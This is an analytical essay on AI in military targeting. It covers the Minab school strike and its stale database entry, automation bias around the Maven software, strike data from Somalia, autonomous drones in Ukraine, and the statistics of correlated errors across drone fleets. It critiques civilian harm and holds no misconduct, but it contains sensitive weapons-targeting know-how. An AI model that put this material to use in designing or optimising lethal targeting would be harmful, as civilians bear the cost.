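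Accounts differ on how the building was coded. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the entry as a naval facility. Newser, relaying the Washington Post, reports that people familiar with the operation said the building was listed as a factory, perhaps through confusion with an arms depot nearby. If it was listed as part of a naval base, the entry was once correct and went out of date. Updating the entry more often might not have helped if it described the wrong building from the start.

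In 2019, one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the database. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

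Most accounts also attribute the mistake partly to old imagery. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least two years and the play area was visible from space. If the figure is right, the imagery's age cannot explain the mistake, because it should already have shown a school. Either nobody examined it closely, or someone did so with the label "military" already in mind.

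Corrections were unlikely because the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes by hand. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

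When entries have to be updated by hand, the work goes to whatever the agency considers urgent. According to The New York Times, the DIA had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority. When the war made the navy one of the main targets, planners needed the entries that had received the least attention.

Errors accumulate in an outdated target list even when sites change slowly. If, hypothetically, 0.2% of the listed sites became civilian each year, then after seven years without updates 1 − 0.998⁷, or 1.4%, of the entries would be wrong. That is 14 sites in a list of 1,000, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A list that is almost entirely correct can therefore still include a school.

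### The checks before launch

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor) that the Minab compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. CENTCOM maintains a list of such targets built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti writes that they have little reason to doubt an entry unless they compare a current satellite picture with an older one.

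The Pentagon expects intelligence officers to update old DIA entries with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A separate process called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether it started the vetting process.

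CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts warning that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said commanders ignored them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets.

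This is the most damaging detail in the public record, and it shows the limits of a general warning. An alert that an entry is old does not tell a commander whether the entry is wrong. If 14 of 1,000 sites are wrong, a commander who dismisses the alert every time will be right 986 times. That experience would make dismissing it seem reasonable, much as a reliable system makes operators less careful.

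Teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm might have looked at the school for a different reason. They help commanders check that targets are military and compile "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and religious sites (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

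If comparing an old picture with a new one takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours. Ten people could do this in about 17 hours each, while one person working 12-hour days would need two weeks. Still, restoring the team would not have guaranteed that errors were caught. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that the cuts stopped the updating of no-strike lists, but also that people there already knew the list was out of date.

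### Whether the software was to blame

Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, but in March officials thought ordinary human error was more likely, The New York Times reported. Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System, but this target had been on file for years. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

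In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. It reported that the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some people at CENTCOM had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on potential targets. Erfan's summary includes this point, as does a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

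These accounts are more consistent than the headlines suggest. The officials in March were asking whether a machine had chosen the school, and nothing published since indicates that one did. The September report concerns a check that staff thought a machine was performing. Software that did not cause a wrong entry can still contribute to a strike if people stop checking because they believe the software does it. This error of omission is a form of automation bias. Palantir's statement is also compatible with this explanation, since it describes what the company considers its job, which evidently differs from what some users expected.

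The public does not know how many users had the wrong idea, or whether any of them handled the Minab file. The September account relies on unnamed officials describing a document that outsiders cannot read, so its claim about overreliance deserves less confidence than the satellite pictures. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version lacked one.

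Albergotti's suggestion that AI would have avoided the error is only partly convincing. Software can compare satellite pictures, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. But by Albergotti's own account, reviewers usually send a target for computer comparison only after they notice an anomaly, so a target that raises no suspicion would not be checked this way.

No published account attributes the strike to a badly trained model, so Minab is weak evidence about how often biased training data causes deaths.

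The case is much better evidence of how errors go undetected. The correct answer was available in public pictures, on a website and in an analyst's note, yet seven years of reviews failed to correct the wrong one. The error was also unusually easy to trace, because investigators could open one record, read its label and compare it with a dated photograph. When a classifier mistakes covered trucks for launchers, there is no such record to check, because the mistake lies in millions of weights. Tracing it would mean recovering the training pictures, the labels, the model version and the live image, which different organisations may hold.

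### What each level takes for granted

The same gaps could let through an outdated target record or a skewed model:

| Level | What it knows | What it assumes | What blocks the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | When and where the data originated | Users will check old data before a strike | Plans for its use are secret |
| Developer | What the model learned and what the software flags | The customer keeps its records current | The contract leaves the data to the customer |
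| Tester | Error rates on the test pictures | The pictures resemble the place of use | A contractor may own the training data |
| Intelligence staff | The current entry and recent reports | The supplier verified the entry, or the software will flag it | Notes sit in systems they do not use |
| Commander | The list and the deadline | Staff have vetted every target | Summaries leave out doubts about single entries |
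| Operator | The coordinates and the launch time | Everyone earlier has checked | No access to the target file |

The rows for testers and operators are inferences, because the published accounts of Minab contain little about either group. The other rows at least partly match what officials have described there.

Suppose an analyst in a snowy region wants to know whether the launcher classifier's training images included snow. Palantir integrates the software, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency may have produced the model, using images that an outside company labelled. The company may not disclose where its footage came from, and the agency may classify the answer. Each of the three could have a legitimate reason to refuse. Because the analyst has a list to finish by evening, they will probably stop asking.

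Many layers of review can look safer than they are. If four reviewers work from separate sources and each catches half of all wrong entries, only one wrong entry in 16 gets through. But if all four read the same database entry and check only whether the target matches it, a wrong entry can pass every time. Each signature on the file may also make the next reviewer more confident.

Data errors can pass through the chain of command in this way without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had used outdated maps, and military planners assumed it had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". Jack Shanahan, the retired general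 who first led Project Maven, made a similar point about Minab, saying that targeting had become moribund as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

According to Erfan's summary, the Maven software cut the time needed to build and vet a target list from hours of staff work to minutes. Staff could have used the time saved on combining data to check that data, but on the first day of the war most of the saved time seems to have gone into striking more targets.

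### Who judges the result

A strike could in principle reveal the error that caused it. The American procedure for learning from strikes is battle damage assessment, which has three stages, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. They do not check whether the target was chosen correctly, so a missile that lands exactly on a wrongly coded building can pass both.

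In the third stage, analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said the military almost always does this right after a noteworthy strike. By early July, nobody had ordered this analysis for Minab. CENTCOM had also "locked down" the findings from investigators' interviews with the people involved, so that only a handful of officers could see them. The sources said this material could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

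An American official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage because the case was so serious, and that it had to stay outside CENTCOM and the agencies that might have played a role in the strike. This concern is reasonable, because the DIA usually performs the third stage and would have been reviewing its own database entry. But one of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and an independent inquiry is no reason to keep practical lessons from officers who are choosing the next targets.

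The investigator submitted a first version of the report in April. In July, more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not released it. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", and has since doubted that any report can be conclusive.

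The Pentagon can work faster. It took less than a month to accept responsibility for the American missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021 and to describe the operation.

The Minab strike drew this much attention because so many children died and because a video showed a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have, hitting the base next door. If the same outdated entry had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the damage assessment would probably have recorded a destroyed naval building. The errors an army learns about are therefore mostly those with many victims and clear footage, and they are not representative of all its errors.

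### The vehicle at Barisha

A smaller strike shows how long AI's part in an attack can stay hidden. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in northwestern Syria. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends. Barakat lost one arm and some of the use of his other hand.

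Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, calls this an AI-powered attack, which is a little too strong. As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander judged it to be a threat in the middle of a raid, though without the detection there might have been no decision to make. If Maven's developers scored that night's detections, they would have counted this one as a notable success, since the software had outperformed the human observers.

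The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. For nearly seven years, anyone examining the strike from outside would have had no reason to ask about the software. Barakat could not have raised the question either, because a person under attack can see the helicopters but not the software detection that sent them.

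### Somalia before and after Maven

Since single cases are so hard to trace, Shabibi looked for a pattern across many strikes. The study, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, uses records of alleged American strikes in Somalia that Airwars has kept since 2007. It compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures, from which the rate per strike follows:

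| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

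The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could also be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would still occur more than a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more harm per strike, even without new software. Airwars also depends on reports from the ground, so its count would rise if local reporting improved between the two periods, even if the harm did not increase.

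The date is an unreliable dividing line because the special forces in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so some of the 153 strikes probably took place without it. A sound comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which are which. The Intercept's article concedes that establishing AI's role from enough cases is "nigh impossible".

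The study therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian harm. It has better grounds for its narrower conclusion that these records do not support the claim that AI made targeting in Somalia safer. If AI had improved safety enough to outweigh the looser rules, deaths per strike would have fallen, but they rose. AI could still have had a smaller benefit that these figures do not reveal.

Repeating the study for the present would be harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders no longer have an official figure to compare with their own.

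Outside records can still change the official count of civilian deaths. In August 2026, a Pentagon report accepted that two American strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented that campaign strike by strike (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). However, accepting a death toll does not establish its cause or, by itself, correct a target database or a model.

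### When a mistaken success becomes a training label

Strike records can fail to correct a model's errors, and can make them worse if developers retrain the model on those records. This applies to errors about vehicles as much as to errors about men whom an army counts as militants by default.

Suppose an army strikes 1,000 vehicles that the launcher classifier has flagged. Of these, 900 are launchers and 100 are milk tankers with covered loads. The people who assess the damage see burnt wrecks from above. They recognise ten of the tankers and record the other 90 as launchers. Developers then add the pre-strike pictures of all 1,000 vehicles to the training data.

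Of the 100 tankers, 90 now carry the label "launcher". If the training data contains no other covered tankers, retraining pushes the score for a covered tanker towards 0.90. A tanker that scored 0.75 before the campaign now scores above a threshold of 0.8 entirely because of earlier mistakes.

Neither the army's strike statistics nor a test on some of these pictures would reveal the problem, because both rely on the same wrong labels.

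Launchers that the model missed are absent from these records. If the model never flags a launcher under a camouflage net, it prompts no strike on that launcher, and no picture of the launcher enters the new data. The model is then retrained on more of the launchers it already recognised, and on objects it mistook for launchers.

There is no public evidence that an army has retrained a targeting model on wrongly recorded strikes. But the conditions for it are common, since armies keep strike footage and developers are short of labelled pictures of real targets. If nobody had reported the children at Minab, a picture of a building with blue and pink walls could have gone into an archive under the label "military facility".

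Correcting such labels would take someone with access to both the strike footage and the reports from the ground. Airwars has names, dates and places, but not the footage or the model's scores. The military has those, but it would have to accept an outsider's record over its own.

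## What happens when weapons select targets themselves in large numbers

Correcting a wrong label requires footage of the strike and someone to review it. When a drone selects its own target and explodes on it while out of radio contact, there may be no footage to review. Such weapons are still rare, but Ukrainian officials attribute three civilian deaths in July 2026 to one of them, and both Russia and Ukraine are testing more.

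### What goes when the operator goes

Suppose the launcher classifier runs on a drone's computer, with the same threshold of 0.7, and the roadside truck again scores 0.83. An analyst using a decision-support system would see a yellow box and might notice that the covered load is a stack of pipes. On the drone, the score controls the steering directly, so the drone dives at the truck without anyone checking the image.

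People disagree about how much that final human check helps. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. That fits the hurried reviews of Lavender's junior targets. But competent people with a few seconds to spare do catch errors. The West Point cadets seem to have kept most of their correct answers when the AI gave them wrong advice.

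A radio link also lets an operator call off an attack after launch, for instance when a bus pulls up beside the truck. Armies give this up because the enemy can jam the link and hills can block it. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, adds another reason. Hitting moving targets far behind the front by remote control requires a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relays, which a drone that searches an area by itself doesn't need.

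The record of the attack can disappear too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, making it hard to determine whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. The onboard computer could store its pictures and scores, but the explosion will often destroy them. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that failed to explode, and those may not be typical.

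### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

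Nearly everything public about the drone comes from one New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, which relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises their case. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Inside them, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It held pictures of the terrain, and the experts worked out from its code what kinds of target the makers had trained the drone to recognise and attack.

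Most of these findings also have a more ordinary explanation:

| Finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone in flight | A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either |
| Jetson Orin computer | The drone could recognise objects | Makers can use the computer for navigation alone |
| Stored terrain pictures | The drone could navigate without satellites | Navigation is separate from choosing a target |
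| Code with types of object | The drone chose its own aim point | Nothing obvious, if the experts read the code correctly |

The drone compares the terrain pictures with its camera images to work out where it is, not to identify targets. Tomahawk cruise missiles already did this in the 1980s, according to Molfar. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does it with a system weighing about 20 kilograms, with an Intel 386 processor, but a board the size of a credit card can now do the same job.

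The case that the drone acted autonomously therefore depends on the code, which the Ukrainian side has apparently not published. Accounts also differ on where the code was found. Meduza reports that it was in the drone that struck the city, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it came from drones that did not explode. Tom's Hardware mentions both this attack and intact test drones. The Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two drones, but their article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians. If the code came only from other drones, investigators have inferred that the fatal one ran the same software, which is likely for drones of one type attacking one city in the same period.

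Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. But outsiders have confirmed the hardware. Nvidia recognised its module in the photographs, though it denied selling the product in Russia. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. The word "documented" is slightly too strong, because only one side has examined the main evidence, though no better explanation of the findings has appeared.

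### The choice of what to look for

The drone hit a wall before it reached any target, so nobody knows whether it had picked out the right object, and these deaths are not evidence of a recognition error. A drone with no image recognition could have flown into the same building.

The people who launched the drone sent it to a petrol station, where it was supposed to choose the exact point to hit, "presumably" propane tanks, according to ZN.UA, a Ukrainian news site. Even if the classifier had worked perfectly, it would have steered an explosive charge into a gas tank at a place where drivers stop to fill up.

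Long before the flight, developers had to collect and label pictures of propane tanks, and programmers had to add propane tanks to the list of things to attack. ZN.UA lists "river", "military truck" and "person" among the categories such systems learn from thousands of images. Of these, only "military truck" includes any judgment about who is using the object. "Person" covers both soldiers and farmers, and a propane tank behind a barracks may look just like one behind a bakery.

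A model can identify objects with high precision even when most of them are not military targets. Suppose 200 drones each attack an object that their model identifies as a propane tank, and 190 of the objects are propane tanks. The model's precision is 95%, but if only 40 of the tanks belong to an army, just 20% of the attacks have hit military property. "Propane tank" is then a poor proxy for a military target. More pictures or better labels would not help, because the model has already learned to recognize propane tanks, as its developers intended.

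An audit of error rates would not reveal the problem, but anyone who could read the list of object types would see it at once. Investigators could read the list in this case because the makers had not encrypted the computer.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". People had chosen the city, the petrol station and the type of object, and the software made only the final choice among the objects it found there. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the wall, or seen the people below and turned away, but one sent to attack a petrol station would quite possibly have carried on.

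### Ukraine's own tests

By one account, Ukraine had already gone further in mid-2024, when it sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist and said, "Everything it sees will be killed." The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records New Scientist's article of 10 June 2026.

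Operators later flew piloted drones into the area to see what had happened. According to UNITED24 Media, they found that the test drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

A supplier of drone technology has a commercial reason to make such a test sound impressive. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* also quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead", but two or three hits from ten drones is a modest result. There is no video to show whether several drones struck the same target, some found nothing, or one hit something that the inspection missed.

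A weapon with that setting hardly needs to distinguish one kind of person from another. It relies on the assumption that only enemy soldiers are in the area. If a villager had come back for a dog, the model could have correctly labelled the villager "person", and its developers would not have counted a false positive.

There is stronger testimony about a second Ukrainian programme. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had lost his post as defence minister by the end of July 2026, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that the tests took place in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea and that nobody was mass-producing the weapon. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those strikes.

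The Crimean tests are hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's own rules. UNITED24 Media reports that those rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. It also reports, in the same article, that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rules may be narrower than they appear, or tests may be exempt.

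### How much autonomy is in mass use

Far more drones use AI only for the last stretch of the flight. Meduza reports that machine vision works at scale only for automatically locking on to and following a target that an operator has already chosen. According to Ukraine, Russia began testing its autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, and these drones are still experimental.

The P1-SUN Long, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, is a typical product. Its developers trained the AI on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). The drone can detect a target by itself from up to 800 metres away, but it attacks only after the operator confirms. At a closing speed of 200 kilometres an hour, it covers 800 metres in about 14 seconds, so the operator has little time to change their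 mind.

The software can still make errors in those seconds. It may switch from a tank to the car beside it, as the tracker in an earlier example switched from a launcher to a bus. But the wrong object has to be close to one that a person chose, whereas a drone that searches a whole district can select the wrong object anywhere in it.

Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, are somewhere in between. LB.ua reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses them to pick out one target on a whole base, and that they can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" may mean only that the drone finishes its approach alone after losing contact.

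Bondar stressed in an earlier interview that "killer robots" were not yet in use on the Ukrainian battlefield (Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The Nightly's *Enter the killer robots* describes AI in Ukrainian weapons as still at an early stage, and most helpful when it spots something like a camouflaged tank for a pilot.

The change to full autonomy could nevertheless come quickly. Once a drone can detect, classify and follow a target, and a person only has to press a button, its makers can remove that step. Molfar argues that this needs no new hardware or software. According to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*, Fedorov, while still minister, said the next step was cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous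 drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. These prospects raise the question of what would change if thousands of such drones ran the same model.

### Errors that come together

Suppose an army's drones carry out 1,000 attacks, and each has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong thing. The army should expect an average of 20 wrong attacks, whether a thousand separate pilots choose the targets or a thousand copies of one program do. But how far a single campaign can stray from that average depends on which of them is choosing.

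Let *N* be the number of attacks, *p* the chance that any one of them is wrong, and *r* the correlation between any two attacks. If *r* is 0, an error in one attack reveals nothing about the others. If *r* is 1, all the attacks are right or wrong together. The variance of the number of wrong attacks is

Var = *N* *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The formula follows from counting each attack as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each count has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each ordered pair of attacks has a covariance of *r p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances. Taking out the common factor gives the formula. The expression in square brackets is the same one used to reduce Ukraine's 5 million video frames to about 99,000 independent ones.

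With independent errors, the variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 19.6, and the standard deviation (its square root) is about 4.4. Most campaigns would have between 11 and 29 wrong attacks, and the chance of 50 would be less than one in a million. With a correlation of only 0.1, the term in brackets equals 100.9, so the variance rises to 1,978 and the standard deviation rises to about 44.

Since no campaign can have fewer than zero errors, a standard deviation of 44 around an average of 20 means that most campaigns have fewer errors than average and a few have far more. For example, the shared model might work well except after fresh snow, which one campaign in 20 encounters. If the model makes 10 errors in each of the 19 ordinary campaigns and 213 in the snowy one, the average is still about 20 and the correlation about 0.1.

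An army that judged this model by its first campaign would most likely see 10 errors in 1,000 attacks and conclude that the error rate was 1%. But at this correlation, 1,000 attacks provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones (1,000 divided by 100.9).

Buying more drones does not average the problem away:

| Attacks | Expected errors | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, *r* = 0.1 |
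|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 443 |

When errors are independent, making the fleet ten times larger widens the spread in the total number of errors only about threefold, so the error rate becomes more predictable. With correlated errors, the spread grows almost in proportion to the fleet.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, because no army has published a correlation for its weapons. The true figure must depend on circumstances. Six drones running the same software that approach the same street at the same minute probably succeed or fail together much of the time. The outcomes of attacks in different months and regions will be less correlated.

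Human errors can also be correlated, as at Minab, where the reviewers all relied on one database entry. But pilots differ in eyesight, experience and mood, and one who notices that the supposed launchers are milk tankers can radio a warning to the rest. A drone without an antenna cannot send a warning, and even with one, its software would first have to detect the mistake.

Shared errors also limit how far large numbers of cheap drones can make up for inaccuracy. Molfar makes the common argument that sheer numbers completely cancel out even a 25% error rate, but this holds only if the drones fail independently. Six drones with that error rate would all fail one time in 4,096 if their failures were independent, but one time in four if they always failed together, for example because the same camouflage net deceived every copy of the model. Even if enough drones hit the target for the attacker's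 purposes, about 250 of every 1,000 would go wrong, and some of those may hit somebody else.

An army could try to reduce the correlation between errors by using several different models, but the models would have to fail under different conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks on the same photographs with different random numbers, and all 50 did badly on pixelated pictures. The networks may not have failed on exactly the same pictures, but a fleet using all 50 would still have performed badly in fog. If several manufacturers train on one national dataset, as Ukrainian companies now can, their products may share more errors than one would expect from separate companies.

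### One update for the whole fleet

According to Small Wars Journal, makers can change an autonomous targeting system through software and spread the change rapidly across units. A fault can spread the same way, whereas an instructor who teaches pilots something wrong affects one class at a time. In an earlier example, retraining left the model unable to detect launchers under camouflage nets. Once technicians install that version, every drone has this weakness.

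Repair is just as fast in principle, which is an advantage over retraining people, because pilots who share a bad habit must each be corrected individually. When Maven's staff added new pictures of Russian tanks, every unit with the updated model could benefit.

Before a fault can be corrected, somebody has to notice it, which is difficult when the drones send back no video. A drone without an antenna cannot receive a correction after launch, and drones stored near the front keep the old software until somebody connects each one to a computer. A commander may therefore have both versions in stock for some weeks.

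If an army launches 100 autonomous attacks a day and a software update raises the share of wrong attacks from 2% to 10%, there will be eight more wrong attacks a day. If the army takes ten days to become suspicious and four more to replace the software, that adds up to 112 additional wrong attacks. With video from every drone, somebody might have noticed the problem on the first evening.

### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

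El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a translation of the Times investigation, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for such weapons since the 2000s. Arkin expects that machines could one day obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and do not have to protect themselves. The United States has argued in United Nations talks that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate.

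Fear and stress can get people killed, as the Vincennes shootdown suggests. A crew under attack may have to fire before it is sure, whereas a cheap drone can fly on when its software identifies a target with low confidence, even if that means losing a drone worth a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Its makers could set a confidence threshold of 0.9 and program it to crash in an empty field if nothing scores that high. They could also program it to attack everything in sight, as in the test near Chasiv Yar, so the benefit depends on how they program it.

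The evidence for the accuracy claim is weaker. ZN.UA writes that self-guided drones find objects by camera more precisely than a human pilot can, but gives no figures. In the 2024 comparison, soldiers recognised tanks more reliably than Maven did. Newer models may do better. The comparison also left out false positives, which matter most here.

Jamming is a more convincing argument for autonomy. A piloted drone that loses its signal in the last few seconds may come down on whatever is below, while onboard guidance can keep it on course to the target. But this is a reason to automate the final approach after a person has chosen the target, not to let the software choose it.

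Air defence is probably where full autonomy would endanger civilians least. Attack drones carry no passengers, and UNITED24 Media reports success rates as high as 95% for AI-assisted Ukrainian interceptor drones. But autonomous air defences could still hit friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, and falling wreckage could injure people on the ground.

In The Nightly, Fedorov calls autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and expects them to protect the countries that have them. This argument for the weapons may be right, but it concerns deterrence, not the number of civilians an attack kills.

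All the humanitarian arguments depend on the attacker wanting to spare civilians. If the attacker is targeting a petrol station, an accurate weapon does not protect the people there.

Total deaths could rise even if each attack becomes less error-prone. If software halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but cheap drones allow an army to attack 3,000 times instead of 1,000, the number of wrong attacks rises from 20 to 30. In the Somali records, too, most of the increase in civilian deaths after 2017 came from the greater number of strikes.

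### What a fair comparison would take

To test the case for autonomy, an army would have to compare attacks in which a pilot chose the target with attacks in which software chose it, in the same places and weather and under the same orders. Commanders could first approve an area and then choose the method at random. Otherwise, they would probably send the autonomous drones to the places with the most jamming or the fewest civilians, and the results would partly reflect those differences.

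For each attack, the army would need to know what the pilot or the software identified as the target, what was actually there and who was hurt. A second drone would have to film the scene, and somebody would have to collect reports from the ground, as Airwars does. The count should include the attacks that pilots called off, since restraint is the main thing that autonomy might remove. It should also include all civilian deaths, whether or not the software made a mistake. Otherwise the three people in Zaporizhzhia would be left out, because the drone there hit a wall.

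To distinguish between error rates of 2% and 1% by the usual statistical standards, an army would need about 2,300 independent attacks of each kind. If the attacks came in operations of 100, and outcomes within each operation had a correlation of 0.1, the number would rise almost elevenfold, to about 25,000 attacks of each kind in some 250 operations. A few successful demonstrations in one district are far too small a sample to show the difference.

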